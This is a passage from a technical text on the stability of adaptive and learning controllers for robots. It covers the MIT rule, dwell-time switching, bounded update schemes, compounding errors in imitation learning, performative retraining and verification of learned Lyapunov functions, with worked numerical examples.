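Let a motor of unknown strength k drive a joint whose position y obeys

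d²y/dt² + a dy/dt + by = kθR.

In the shorthand used earlier, the plant is k/(s² + as + b). R is a constant command, and θ is an adjustable gain that should make up for the unknown k. A reference model has already settled at y_m = mR, where m is its steady gain, and the error is e = y − y_m. The MIT rule moves θ down the gradient of e², which for this plant means

dθ/dt = −γ e y_m.

Differentiating the plant equation once and substituting the rule gives a single equation for the error:

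d³e/dt³ + a d²e/dt² + b de/dt + γkmR² e = 0.

The equation's solutions die out only if γkmR² is less than ab, where γ is the learning rate, k the motor strength, m the model gain and R the command. R is squared because it scales both the rate of learning and the effect of θ on the joint.

With a, b, k and m all equal to 1 and γ = 0.1, the stability limit is R = 3.16. At R = 3, the oscillations halve about every 26 seconds. At R = 4, with the same learning rate and plant, they double about every six seconds. An engineer who tested this controller only with commands up to 3 would have missed the instability.

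No fixed value of θ makes the system unstable here, because θ only scales the command and feeds nothing back from the output. Only the learning rule creates feedback. When the joint oscillates at √b radians per second, its response is a quarter of a cycle late, and the integration in the learning rule adds another quarter, so the correction arrives half a cycle late and pushes the wrong way. Annaswamy and Fradkov attribute the early instabilities to this phase lag. They add that, in hindsight, the rule was based on only part of a Lyapunov function, since it reduced the performance error but ignored the parameter error.

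A controller designed from a full Lyapunov function can still be sensitive in practice to its tuning and the size of its commands. *Robust MRAC augmentation of flight control laws for center of gravity adaptation* (2016) describes a simulated aircraft controller of this kind. A tuning that worked for small commands made the loop unstable for large ones, and a tuning for large commands performed poorly on small ones.

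The remedy suggested there is to normalise the learning rule. For the joint, this could mean dividing the rule's right-hand side by 1 + y_m². The term γR² then becomes γR²/(1 + R²), which never exceeds 0.1, so the joint is stable for every constant command. The division also slows learning when commands are large, and at R = 4 the rate falls to about a seventeenth of what it was.

### Learning slowly

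Designers most often deal with these problems by making learning much slower than the motion. Write the rule as dθ/dt = εg(x, θ), with ε small. If θ barely moves while the state settles, one can analyse the two separately. The designer holds θ fixed and finds the motion that x settles into, then averages g over that motion to get a function ḡ(θ). What remains is

dθ/dt = εḡ(θ),

which contains no x. Averaging matters when the command varies, because only the mean of g moves θ in the long run.

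For the joint under a constant command, the settled error is (θ − 1)R, so averaging predicts that the parameter error shrinks at a rate of 0.1R² per second. At R = 1 that is 0.10, close to the exact rate of 0.11. At R = 3 averaging predicts a smooth decay that halves the error in 0.8 seconds, but the system actually oscillates for minutes. At R = 4 it predicts even faster convergence, but the system diverges. The averaged equation is stable for every R, so it can't be used to find where the approximation fails. The joint's own motion decays at a rate of 0.5 per second, and of these three cases, learning is clearly slower than that only at R = 1.

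The theorems behind the method require every frozen loop in the range to converge exponentially, at a rate with a common lower limit. If the averaged equation also has an exponentially stable resting point inside the range, then for all sufficiently small ε the real parameters stay close to the averaged ones, and the whole system is stable near that point. The theorems rarely give a usable number for how small ε must be. The averaged equation can also move the parameters in the wrong direction, and the sum of signal powers that Kokotovic and colleagues derived tests whether it does.

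For the matrices A and B, it is possible to say how slow is slow enough. Join them by a continuous family of settings,

[ −0.1  q ; −10/q  −0.1 ],

with q running from 1, which gives A, to 10, which gives B. For each q, V = (10/q)x₁² + qx₂² loses energy at a rate of 0.2V. Moving q adds energy at a rate of at most V times the rate of change of ln q. The system is therefore stable if ln q always changes by less than 0.2 per second, which means that q grows or shrinks by at most about a fifth each second. Getting from A to B then takes at least 11.5 seconds.

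A steady sweep would be much safer than this bound suggests, because it adds energy in one part of each turn and removes nearly as much in the next. The dangerous changes are synchronized with the motion, as the quarter-turn switches were. Unfortunately, the timing of a learning rule's changes depends on the motion. The term x² in the forearm's rule rises and falls twice in every swing, as often as the controller switched from A to B and back.

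Slow learning can allow large errors when the plant changes suddenly. Suppose the forearm is nearly upright, with a lean of 0.01 and a gain of k = 2, when somebody puts a heavy weight in the hand, which raises a from 1 to 5. By the earlier formula, the lean peaks at about 3/√γ, which is 0.3 for γ = 100, 3 for γ = 1 and 30 for γ = 0.01. If learning is too slow to affect the motion, the lean reaches 1 in about a second and a half. The frozen loop is unstable from the moment the weight is added, so the theorems about slow learning no longer apply when adaptation is most important.

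### Choosing among ready-made controllers

Instead of adjusting a parameter bit by bit, a designer can prepare several controllers in advance and switch between them. A program called a supervisor monitors how the plant responds and selects which controller to use. Switching can be much faster, but the supervisor may have to try a bad controller to detect that it is bad.

*Online Learning for Supervisory Switching Control* (2026) analyses a learner that tries candidates on the live plant for episodes of fixed length, some of them potentially destabilising. Once the learner has identified the matching controller, the loop follows a stable trajectory. Before that, the proof limits the growth of disturbances only by the factor

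Rᵀ/(R − 1),

where T is the number of time steps spent on trials and R, which must exceed 1, is the most that any pairing of plant and controller can stretch the state in one step. With R = 1.1 and 100 steps of trials, the factor is about 138,000. The analysis calls its bound conservative, and a real run would probably do far better. For a robot near people, though, a guarantee of that size is worth little.

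### A model that fits only the old controller

Iterative redesign is another way to avoid trying bad controllers. Engineers record data under the present controller, fit a model, use the model to design a better controller, install it and repeat. Anderson points out that a fitted model is valid only for a restricted range of controllers, so a change that an adaptive algorithm recommends may introduce instability.

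A model that fits well at low gain can be badly wrong at high gain. Consider the plants 1/(s + 1) and 1/[(s + 1)(0.1s + 1)], which differ only in the second plant's additional lag of 0.1 seconds. Let the controller be u = K(r − y), and let the command r step from 0 to 1. With K = 1, both outputs settle at 0.5 and never differ by more than 0.063, so with a little sensor noise an engineer could easily choose the simpler model. With K = 100, the simpler model predicts that the output will rise to 0.99 in a few hundredths of a second without overshooting, but the second plant overshoots by 58 per cent and oscillates about five times a second. Adding a further lag of 0.02 seconds to the second plant would hardly change the output at K = 1, but it makes the loop unstable at K = 100.

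Two plants can also respond alike at high gain but differently at low gain. At K = 100, the plants 1/s and 1/(s + 1) respond almost identically, but at K = 0.1 the first settles at 1 and the second at 0.09. More data from the old controller would not help much in either case, because that controller hardly excites the behaviour that distinguishes the plants.

A cautious designer can make changes small enough to be safe without trusting the model. Let H be the response of the output to an extra signal at the motor, measured with the present controller running. The new controller differs from the old by some amount Δ, and the change sends a signal once round a loop made of H and Δ. If the present loop is stable and

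|Δ| × |H| < 1 at every frequency,

the signal shrinks each time round, and the new loop is stable as well. This is a form of the small-gain theorem. It uses the real plant, hidden lags included, because H comes from the real loop.

For the plant with the additional lag, the peak of H at K = 1 is 0.5, so the gain may rise by less than 2. If H is measured again after each change, K can go from 1 to nearly 3, then to nearly 7, and reach 100 in eight steps. The permitted steps grow more slowly than the gain because a resonance appears and raises the peak of H. By K = 26 the output already overshoots by about a third, which the simple model could not produce, so the designer has good reason to stop and fit a new model. The condition covers the permanent replacement of one linear controller by another, but does not specify how soon the next replacement may follow.

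### Waiting between changes

In the usual theory of switching, each switch adds some energy to the loop, which then needs time to dissipate it. *Stabilizing switching signals* (2013) explains dwell time, the minimum interval between switches, this way.

Hespanha and Morse (1999), in *Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time*, allow occasional quick switches as long as the average is slow. They require the number of switches in any interval of length t to be at most

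N₀ + t/τ.

Here τ is the average dwell time, and N₀, which they call the chatter bound, allows a burst of extra switches. Suppose each setting's Lyapunov function decays as e^(−2λt), and no switch can multiply the energy by more than μ. After N switches in time t, the energy is at most μᴺe^(−2λt) times its starting value. It therefore dies away whenever

τ > ln μ / (2λ).

For A and B, μ is 10 and 2λ is 0.2, so the average interval between switches must exceed 11.5 seconds. This is close to the true limit, since switching every 11.42 seconds, after eleven half turns and a quarter turn, still makes the state grow by about 1 per cent per switch.

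The continuous change from A to B also needed 11.5 seconds, and dividing the change into smaller steps does not shorten it. With ten equal steps in ln q, each step can raise the energy by at most 26 per cent and needs a wait of 1.15 seconds, so the total is still 11.5 seconds. Limiting the size of each update is therefore not enough without also limiting how often updates occur.

Waiting has its own danger. A supervisor with a fixed dwell time must keep a bad controller in the loop until the time is up. Hespanha and Morse warn that a nonlinear plant can reach infinity before then, as the forearm with the cubic term could. Their alternative uses hysteresis. The supervisor keeps a score for each of m candidate models, namely its squared prediction errors with older errors counting for less, and switches only when another model's score is better by a factor of 1 + h. If the scores forget at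 a rate of 2λ, now a setting the designer chooses, this produces an average dwell time of

τ = ln(1 + h)/(2λm).

With five candidates and λ = 0.01 per second, the time between switches is about 6.9 seconds if a switch requires a score twice as good, and just under one second if it requires a score only 10 per cent better.

Hespanha and Morse's proof covers bounded noise and disturbances, and it holds even if the switching never stops. Most earlier analyses of hysteresis required the switching to stop, which was a weakness because noise can keep a supervisor switching forever. But the proof assumes a linear plant that exactly matches one of the candidate models.

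### A budget for updates

Nobody can compute μ beforehand for a neural controller that retrains while it operates, because it doesn't choose from a fixed list. Saccani and colleagues limit its updates through finite gain, which means that the size of the response to any input is at most a fixed multiple of the size of the input. At each update, the new controller starts with an empty memory and receives the current state x as its first input. The update therefore has the same effect as an outside disturbance of size |x|. If the plant has gain G and the new controller has gain M, the update contributes at most G(M + 1)|x| to the motion over the following interval.

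Each update i has a budget r. The new controller may take over only when |x| is no larger than a threshold ε, chosen so that

G(M + 1)ε ≤ r.

If the controllers' gains have a common upper limit and the squares of all the budgets have a finite sum, then any disturbance of finite energy produces a motion of finite energy, however many updates take place. The theorem also covers other measures of signal size. It doesn't require the new controller to be optimal, so the computer can stop training early and still install the result.

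If G = 2, M = 4 and the first budget is 1, the first update is allowed when |x| is at most 0.1. If each budget is half the one before, the thresholds for the next four updates are 0.05, 0.025, 0.0125 and 0.00625. A constant disturbance that keeps |x| at 0.01 would therefore block the fifth update and all later ones. This version of the theorem doesn't cover such a disturbance, because its energy is infinite. If the designer requires only bounded motion under bounded disturbances, the budgets need only stay bounded, and learning can continue indefinitely.

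Saccani and colleagues turn the condition into two procedures. The first attempts an update on a schedule and chooses the new controller to suit the current state. With the same plant and budget, a state of 0.1 permits a gain of up to 4, a state of 0.4 permits only 0.25, and at 0.5 or above the old controller stays in place. The second fixes the highest permissible gain and waits to update until the state is small enough. Neither has a minimum dwell time, because a small state at the moment of change makes that wait unnecessary.

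They tried the scheduled procedure on two simulated tasks in which point masses move under friction and receive a new command every 0.05 seconds. In one task, two masses had to pass through a narrow valley without colliding, and the controller attempted an update every 0.1 seconds. Over 50 runs, its average penalty, which combined distance from the target, effort and closeness to obstacles, was 35.1 per cent lower than that of a network trained beforehand and then frozen. When two sudden impulses disturbed the masses, the penalty was 40.3 per cent lower.

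In the other task, one mass followed a circle among two moving obstacles for 15 seconds, with an attempted network update at every step. Over 50 runs, updating gave a lower and less variable cost than either the frozen network or a planner that recomputed its commands at every step. Both tasks compare updating the network with not updating it, so they are evidence that live updates can be worthwhile, but they don't test how often unrestricted updates would have caused instability.

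The guarantee also depends on work done before any learning starts. A fixed controller already stabilises the masses, and the network only adds to its commands. The designer also needs an upper bound on G. Saccani and colleagues compute one from a model with the least favourable friction. If the designer underestimated G by a constant factor, the contributions would grow by that factor, and their squares would still have a finite sum. But the motion could be larger than planned, which matters if someone is standing nearby.

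An inaccurate plant model is a greater threat. The controller infers the disturbance by subtracting the model's prediction from the measured state, then feeds it to the network. If the model is wrong, as it would be with the weight in the forearm's hand, the effects of the network's own commands also show up as disturbances. This creates a feedback loop that the theorem does not cover, and Saccani and colleagues leave such mismatch to future work.

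### Updating a robot that is already working

A software update to a robot is also a switch between controllers. Testing the old and new versions separately shows little about how the robot will behave when one replaces the other. Installing the update while the robot is still, and not changing the software again for a while, removes most of the risk from the switch. The elbow exoskeleton whose code changes only between trials has this advantage over OLIVE, which changes its weights as the wearer walks.

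A system is still only if the controller's memory, which is part of the state, has also settled. An arm that holds 2 kilograms half a metre from the joint needs about 10 newton metres of torque. If the old program built up that torque in an integrator and the new one starts with its integrator at zero, the arm begins to fall at once, even though nothing was moving at the handover. In Saccani and colleagues' scheme, each update resets only the network's memory, while the fixed controller keeps running.

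Stopping the robot doesn't make the new version's model more accurate. If engineers designed the update from logs of the old version, a stiffer or faster controller may excite lags that barely appear in those logs. If they raise the gain in stages and measure at each stage, they have a chance to notice these lags.

Returning to the old version is also a switch, and alternating between two controllers can cause swings even when both pass every test. This can happen under a rule many engineers would consider prudent, in which the robot falls back on a cautious controller whenever its motion looks abnormal and resumes the new one when the motion looks normal again. Under this rule, switching depends on the motion, as it did under the quarter-turn rule for A and B. Keeping the cautious controller in charge until the robot comes to rest avoids the problem, provided that controller can bring the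 robot to rest from the state in which it takes over.

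## When the learner's own actions change its data

A network whose weights are fixed after training cannot drift, burst or switch at a bad moment. It can still fail, because its commands affect which states the machine reaches, and those may differ from the states in its training data. Machine-learning researchers call this difference distribution shift.

The forearm near upright shows how a network can pass its tests and still make the loop unstable. Suppose an expert balances the arm with u = −2x, so skilfully that the recorded lean never exceeds 0.01. A network that learned u = −0.9x from this record would be wrong by at most 0.011 on the recorded data, an error that sensor noise could easily hide. But when the network controls the motor, dx/dt = 0.1x, so a lean of 0.01 grows to 1 in about 46 units of time. By then the command is wrong by 1.1, a hundred times the largest error on the record.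 A less skilful expert would have supplied better data, because larger leans would have made the network's error easier to detect.

Studies of simulated driving have found similar results. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, compared published scores for seven driving systems. Systems whose predicted paths matched recorded ones more closely did not reliably drive better (rank correlation −0.36, p = 0.43). UniAD had the smallest path error of the seven but the second-worst driving score. Seven systems are too few to rule out a moderate relationship. However, a different score, which penalises predicted collisions and rewards progress, had a rank correlation of 0.90 with driving performance across eight systems.

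### How errors compound

Much of the theory comes from imitation learning, in which a network learns to copy an expert's recorded actions. Suppose the network picks a wrong action with probability p at each step, measured on states that the expert visited, and each step carries a penalty between 0 and 1. Ross and Bagnell proved in 2010 that over T steps the network's total penalty is at most T²p higher than the expert's. After one mistake the network may be somewhere the expert never went, so every remaining step may go wrong too. With p = 0.001 and T = 100, the bound on the extra penalty is 10, compared with about 0.1 if no mistake led to another.

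Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed DAgger (dataset aggregation) as a remedy. The network controls the machine, an expert labels the states the machine reaches with the right actions, and the network retrains on all the data so far. After enough rounds, the extra cost is roughly uTp, where p is now the error rate on states the network reaches when it is in control. Here u is the most that one wrong action can add to the expert's later costs, so it is small if the expert can recover quickly.

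One test of DAgger used a racing game in which the kart could fall off the track. Training on more laps by a human expert did not reduce the falls, because the laps were nearly all alike and never showed the expert recovering from a mistake. With DAgger, at one lap per round, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds. In a second game, a learner trained only on the expert's play often got stuck against obstacles, because the expert always jumped before getting that close.

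DAgger cannot help with every task. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that, in the worst case, no algorithm can keep error from growing quadratically with the length of the task, even if it can consult an expert.

These bounds count mistakes, which suits pressing a button, but a steering command is nearly always slightly wrong. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved that error can then grow exponentially with the number of steps, even if the plant returns to rest on its own and the expert's loop is stable. Their proof uses two plants, each with its own expert, that a learner cannot distinguish using the demonstrations. Each expert's actions would destabilise the other plant. Doing nothing would keep either plant stable but would not imitate the expert. The result covers networks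 whose output is a smooth function of the current state, plus noise that does not depend on the state. If the plant itself may be unstable, no method that learns from demonstrations alone can avoid exponential growth in the worst case.

More varied demonstrations help, and action chunking can too. In action chunking, the network predicts several commands and the robot carries them out before using new measurements. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) recommends both. Goyal (2026) points out in *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* that the guarantee for chunking assumes that small errors die out at a fixed rate while the robot executes the commands.

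Goyal tested whether small errors grow or shrink in twelve simulated manipulation tasks by slightly changing one command and tracking the deviation for up to 24 steps. When the remaining commands were replayed unchanged, the fitted trend showed the deviation at least doubling over 24 steps at 3 to 31 per cent of states, depending on the data set, and at least halving at no more than 5.5 per cent in any data set. Letting the network replan at every step almost never turned a growing error into a shrinking one. However, errors grew mostly in the first few steps and then levelled off, so exponential growth throughout a task is probably a worst case.

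The success of chunking is weak evidence of compounding errors, because it can also be explained by the expert's use of memory. In *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) found that the best chunk length depended more on whether the expert had relied on memory. Networks given a long enough history of observations did best when they replanned at every step.

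### Retraining on data that the model has changed

An obvious response to distribution shift is to retrain on data from deployment, but the new model changes the data again. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call predictions performative if they influence what they predict. They derive a condition under which repeated retraining settles, using three numbers:

- ε, the sensitivity: changing the parameters by one unit shifts the distribution of the data by at most ε. The shift is the smallest average distance by which one would have to move the data to turn one distribution into the other.
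- β, the smoothness: moving either a data point or the parameters by one unit changes the loss's gradient by at most β.
- γ, the strong convexity: the loss has a curvature of at least γ in every direction.

If ε < γ/β, retraining converges to a single model that is the best fit to the data it produces. Each round multiplies the distance to that model by at most εβ/γ. At or above the threshold, retraining is not guaranteed to converge, and Perdomo and colleagues give examples in which it doesn't.

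One of the paper's examples is the rule θ → 1 + εθ with a squared-error loss, for which γ = β and the threshold is 1. This rule could describe a delivery drone. Let θ be the battery mass, in kilograms, that a model predicts a trip will need. The crew loads that much, but carrying the battery also takes energy, so the trip needs 1 + εθ kilograms. The crew then retrains the model on the flight log.

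With ε = 0.5, a first prediction of 3 leads to 2.5, 2.25 and 2.125, and the predictions approach 2, a battery size that is exactly enough. With ε = 1.1, the same first prediction leads to 4.3, 5.7 and 7.3, and the prediction reaches 23.7 after ten rounds. No battery is large enough in this second case, because carrying each extra kilogram of battery takes more than another kilogram of battery.

Retraining can also converge to a bad model. If the drone can lift at most 20 kilograms of battery, retraining with ε = 1.1 stops at 20, but the trip requires 23. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) includes a problem in which retraining converges to the model with the highest loss when each model is evaluated on the data it produces.

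Learning can also be unstable when the data respond abruptly to the model's predictions. Suppose a fleet of robots uses a corridor only when a model puts the chance of congestion below one half, and the corridor is congested exactly when they use it. If the model retrains on only the latest data, its prediction alternates between 0 and 1 forever, whereas averaging all past data keeps it around one half. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, prove more generally that if a learner's average loss approaches that of the best fixed model in hindsight, choosing at random among the models it has produced is stable, however the data respond. This is reassuring for a forecaster, but on a robot, choosing among models can mean switching controllers, which has its own dangers.

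Requiring strong convexity also rules out most neural networks, whose loss is not convex in the weights. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) shows that retraining can still converge under a different assumption about how the data respond to the model.

The original framework assumes that a given model always produces the same distribution of data, but a robot's next state depends on its last one. *Performative Control for Linear Dynamical Systems* (Cai, Han and Cao, 2024) extends the framework to linear systems whose dynamics change with the control policy. If the dynamics are stable, a stable policy exists when the sum over the whole run of the dynamics' sensitivities to the policy is small enough. If the dynamics are unstable, the condition requires earlier sensitivities to be smaller, because their effects have longer to grow. The paper's numerical test concerns stock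 investment, so the size of these sensitivities for a robot remains an open question.

### Lippi's three errors

*Learning Changes the World and Then What Was Learned has Changed* (Lippi, 2026) traces the problem through the life of a network in a control loop. In Lippi's earlier work on disturbance compensation and gait segmentation, networks that performed well offline did worse in closed loop and needed continuous learning to recover.

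The identification error arises while engineers collect data. An unstable robot needs a baseline controller to keep it upright, and that controller reacts to disturbances. If a steady wind pushes a joint left and the controller pushes right in response, the logged commands appear to move the joint less than they really do. A network fitted to that log would underestimate the motor's effect on the joint.

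The action error appears at deployment. The network's commands move the machine away from the recorded states, and its loss rises.

In live learning, the best parameters change with the state, so the learner follows a moving target. Lippi defines the tracking error as the gap between the current parameters and the best ones. In the simulation, however, the term means the mean squared distance between the joint and its reference path.

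Lippi's first theorem concerns a frozen network whose parameters θ_off differ from the best ones, θ*. Let S be the sensitivity of the state to the parameters. It obeys

S(next) = ΦS + Λ,

where Φ describes how the closed loop carries a deviation to the next step, and Λ how strongly a parameter change acts on the state. If the loop is stable and the parameter error affects the motion at all, the state settles away from its ideal value by about

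Δx ≈ (I − Φ)⁻¹Λ(θ_off − θ*).

For instance, if Φ is 0.8 and the parameter error adds 0.01 at each step, the deviation settles at 0.05. If the loss is lowest at the equilibrium, the extra loss near it is about half the curvature times the deviation squared.

This result is fairly weak because it applies to any wrong parameter in a stable loop, including a live learner's parameter before the learner converges. It is also only a local approximation that treats Φ as constant. If Φ varies, stability at each frozen value does not guarantee that the loop is stable, as the switching between matrices A and B showed. The theorem assumes a stable loop and concludes that the deviation is bounded, so it cannot explain why a frozen network would diverge. According to Lippi, the network diverges because the small shift carries the machine into regions where the approximation fails.

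The second theorem is about how fast a live learner may change. It assumes that the plant settles exponentially for any fixed parameters, and that the gradient of the settled plant's loss changes by at most L times the change in the parameters. That loss then falls at every step if the step size is below 2/L, the limit for gradient descent given earlier. The loss does not include the plant's motion before it settles.

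A live learner has to use the plant's actual motion. Suppose x(next) = 0.9x + 0.1θ and the loss is ½(x − 1)². For fixed θ, x settles at θ, so L is 1 and the theorem allows any step size below 2. But the learner measures x before it has settled, so its rule is

θ(next) = θ − η(x − 1).

With this rule, the pair (x, θ) is stable only for η below 1. At η = 1.5, the errors oscillate and double about every 28 steps. The theorem therefore assumes the time-scale separation that its limit is meant to ensure.

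### The oscillator simulation

Lippi tested the argument on a simulated joint with one degree of freedom, described as a Duffing oscillator:

x(next) = 1.05x + 0.15x³ + u + w.

Here x is the joint's angle in radians, u is the control and w is random noise with a standard deviation of 0.025. Stops limit the joint to ±5 radians. A baseline controller first moved the joint along a sine wave of 0.3 radians while Lippi recorded 150 samples. A network with eight hidden units learned from these samples and was then added to the baseline controller, which stayed on. At deployment the joint had to follow a much larger wave.

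The frozen network diverged in 64 of 100 runs. The first five rows of the table are averages over the other 36, and the last two are separate benchmarks. The right-hand column is the square root of the middle one.

| Controller | Mean squared error | Typical error, radians |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline alone | 0.2037 | 0.45 |
| Frozen network | 0.1218 | 0.35 |
| Live network, limited updates | 0.0044 | 0.07 |
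| Live network, learning slowly | 0.7096 | 0.84 |
| Live network, learning fast without limits | 19.3 | 4.4 |
| Classical adaptive controller | 0.0062 | 0.08 |
| Frozen network, bias-free identification | 0.2122 | 0.46 |

The frozen network's average error of 0.1218 looks better than the baseline's only because it leaves out the 64 runs in which the frozen network failed. The other controllers' averages leave out the same runs, which may have had the most difficult noise, so the live network's 0.0044 is not its expected error over all 100 runs.

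The plant itself explains much of the divergence. The cubic term adds only 0.004 radians per step at 0.3 radians, well below the noise, so the calibration data could hardly reveal it, but at 1.5 radians it adds 0.5. It also pushes the joint outwards, and with the target at zero it outweighs the correction from the baseline's proportional gain of 0.6 beyond about 1.9 radians. The baseline therefore fails a requirement of both theorems, that it keep the loop stable everywhere. In one run the sensitivity S reached about 4 × 10¹⁴, whereas it would have stayed bounded if the first theorem's premises had held.

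In the experiment, both the network's commands and the larger reference wave that Lippi chose moved the joint to new states. A test with the original wave would have shown how much of the shift the network caused by itself. The same problem affects the frozen network with bias-free identification, which distorted the wave's amplitude by 48 per cent. Removing the bias could not supply information about the cubic term that the data lacked. The bias was probably small anyway, because the noise was independent from step to step and the baseline could not react to a push before it arrived.

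For live learning, the simulation is good evidence that the update rule matters, but not good evidence that the proven limit matters. Lippi notes that computing L during operation is impractical and instead clips the gradient to a maximum size of 0.5. Clipping limits how far the parameters move at each step, but it doesn't make them converge. In the earlier example of a loss with curvature 10 and a step size of 0.21, clipping at 0.5 stops the parameter from diverging but leaves it oscillating forever, about 0.05 to either side of the minimum.

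The version with an error of 19.3 learned faster and also had no clipping, so the comparison cannot show which change caused the failure. The slow learner did worse on average than the baseline alone, so slower learning was evidently not always safer here. The slow learner's results varied widely between runs, which suggests that a few very bad runs raised its average error.

The classical adaptive controller came close to the live network, with a typical error of 0.08 radians against 0.07. Its model was linear in its parameters, and Lippi attributes the remaining error to the missing cubic term. But a model that is linear in its parameters can include a cubic term, as the forearm controller's did with the gain k₃. Lippi did not report testing a controller with that term, which might have removed the network's small advantage on this plant. A network would be more useful where nobody knows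 which terms are missing.

### What freezing leaves in place

Lippi's simulation supports the conclusion that a network trained only on small movements needed more information before it could control large ones. It doesn't establish Lippi's broader conclusion that live learning, kept slower than the motion, is necessary for safe continuous operation. Engineers could also have obtained that information by enlarging the reference wave in stages and retraining the network between runs. This would resemble DAgger, which Lippi leaves for future comparison.

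Freezing a network's parameters removes the instability caused by changing them, but the network's commands can still cause instability. The forearm with u = −0.9x falls even though its gain never changes, and freezing prevents the controller from correcting that gain during the fall. Trouble-free hours with a frozen network are evidence only about the states it reached in those hours, so a larger movement or a heavier load can expose an error that has been there since training.

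## Neural networks as controllers and models of motion

A Lyapunov function can cover every state in a region, including states the robot never reached in testing. But such a function is harder to find and check for a neural network than for the adaptive controllers described earlier, because the network's weights affect its output in a more complicated way.

### What a network gives up

Slotine and Li's proof requires a model that is linear in its parameters. A network is not linear in its weights, even with a single hidden unit:

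Φ(x, θ) = w₂ tanh(w₁x).

The weights (1, 1) and (−1, −1) produce the same output, but their average, (0, 0), produces none. Larger networks have far more duplicates. Reordering the 24 units of one hidden layer, along with their connections, gives about 6 × 10²³ settings with identical behaviour. Including the squared distance to the "right" weights in a Lyapunov function therefore means choosing one of these settings arbitrarily, and a network's output can be exactly right while that distance stays large. Learning can also get stuck. If both weights in the two-weight network are zero, a small change in either one alone has no effect on the output, so gradient descent never moves them. Starting with all parameters at zero did not cause this problem for Slotine and Li's simulated arm.

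A network usually can't match the plant exactly either. Patil (2026), in *Neural ODEs Meet Concurrent Learning*, writes the unknown part of a robot's motion as

f(x) = Φ(x, θ*) + ε(x),

where θ* is the best setting of the weights and ε is the approximation error that remains even then. A bigger network can make ε smaller, but a proof has to treat it as a disturbance that never stops. Such proofs usually conclude that the error becomes small and stays small, whereas the standard proof concludes that it goes to zero.

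The bound on ε also holds only within a chosen region. Suppose the forearm near upright has an extra cubic term, so that dx/dt = x + x³ + u, and the controller is u = −3x − Φ(x). Suppose also that the network Φ matches x³ exactly for leans up to 1, then levels off at 1 because tanh units have limited output. Up to a lean of 1, the loop is dx/dt = −2x, and the arm returns quickly. Beyond that, the loop is dx/dt = x³ − 2x − 1, and the arm falls from any lean greater than 1.62. A proof for leans up to 1 would be correct but would not cover an arm pushed further.

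### Motions with stability built in

In learning from demonstration, a person guides the robot's hand through a task a few times, and a program fits a rule dx/dt = f(x) that gives the hand's velocity at every position x. If the target is an asymptotically stable equilibrium of this rule, the hand still reaches it after a moderate push off course. The pioneering method for learning such a rule was SEDS (Stable Estimator of Dynamical Systems), which Khansari-Zadeh and Billard published in 2011. It builds f from a mixture of Gaussians and accepts only parameters for which a quadratic function V(x) decreases along the motion everywhere except at the target.

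This restriction reduces accuracy, as Pathak, Aboudonia and colleagues point out in *A Robust Task-Level Control Architecture for Learned Dynamical Systems* (2025). If V is the squared distance to the target, the hand has to get closer to the target at every moment. A person demonstrating how to reach around a vase moves their hand away from the target for part of the way, and SEDS cannot reproduce that part.

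Later methods learn V as well. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Stabilizing Dynamic Systems through Neural Network Learning*, use

V(x) = (g(x) + δ)|x|²,

where g is a network whose output is never negative and δ is a small positive number. Another network proposes a velocity. The method keeps the part of that velocity that runs along the contours of V, and replaces the part that crosses them with one that always points downhill. The hand can then move away from the target for a while, provided that V falls. However, the formula for V doesn't rule out a second valley away from the target. At the bottom of such a valley no movement lowers V, and the formula for the velocity divides by zero.

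In *Safe and Stable Neural Network Dynamical Systems for Robot Motion Planning*, Binny, Anand and colleagues (2025) trained three networks together: one for the motion, one for V, and one for a barrier function that keeps the hand away from fixed obstacles. They compared their method, S²-NNDS, with an earlier one that uses only polynomials, on eight handwritten shapes with obstacles. The polynomial method produced no satisfactory motion for two shapes whose demonstrations were unsafe. The networks followed the demonstrations more closely on four of the other six, but on the letter N their mean squared error was 0.084, against 0.020 for the polynomial method. With obstacles from the earlier study, each method had the smaller error on two of four shapes. The networks therefore have a clearer advantage in the range of tasks they can handle than in accuracy.

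All these proofs cover only the planned motion. Pathak and colleagues point out that the proofs assume a "perfect executor", a low-level controller that carries out every velocity command exactly. The plan dx/dt = −5x is stable, but a robot that executed each command 0.4 seconds late would swing more and more widely, because 5 × 0.4 exceeds the stability limit of π/2. Pathak and colleagues add a controller that estimates the mismatch between planned and actual motion and corrects for it. A low-pass filter keeps the fast, noisy part of the estimate out of the commands.

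### Learning a Lyapunov function and checking it

When the controller is already a neural network, the usual way to prove stability is to alternate between a learner and a verifier. The learner trains a candidate Lyapunov function V on a sample of states, with a loss that penalises any state where V is not positive or does not fall. The verifier then searches the region for states that violate these conditions and adds them to the training data. The process ends when the verifier finds no more counterexamples. V guarantees stability only if the search cannot miss one.

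Lu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lyapunov Stability Learning with Nonlinear Control via Inductive Biases*, show how a weak verifier can pass an invalid function. Some verifiers skip a small disc around the equilibrium, where the candidate function V and its rate of change are both close to zero and difficult to check. When Lu and colleagues reran two methods of this kind, some of the functions that passed were "fake", meaning that they met the conditions outside the disc but were not Lyapunov functions. Even when the function is genuine, passing this check proves only that the state reaches the disc.

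Lu and colleagues designed their own V to be positive everywhere except at the equilibrium, so that the verifier would only have to check that V falls. One term of the formula is meant to keep V positive, but as printed, that term is zero wherever the deviations from equilibrium add up to zero, for instance at an angle of 1 and a speed of −1. A strict check that V falls would still catch any state where V was wrongly zero, because V cannot fall below zero.

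For a pendulum balanced upright, their check uses a grid with a spacing of 0.002 in both angle and speed, which gives about 16 million points. V could still rise between these points. No state is more than 0.0014 from a grid point, so if dV/dt changes by at most L per unit of distance, the check proves that V falls wherever dV/dt is below −0.0014L at the grid points. No grid can meet this condition close to the equilibrium, where dV/dt goes to zero, so a proof there needs a separate argument, usually one based on a linear approximation.

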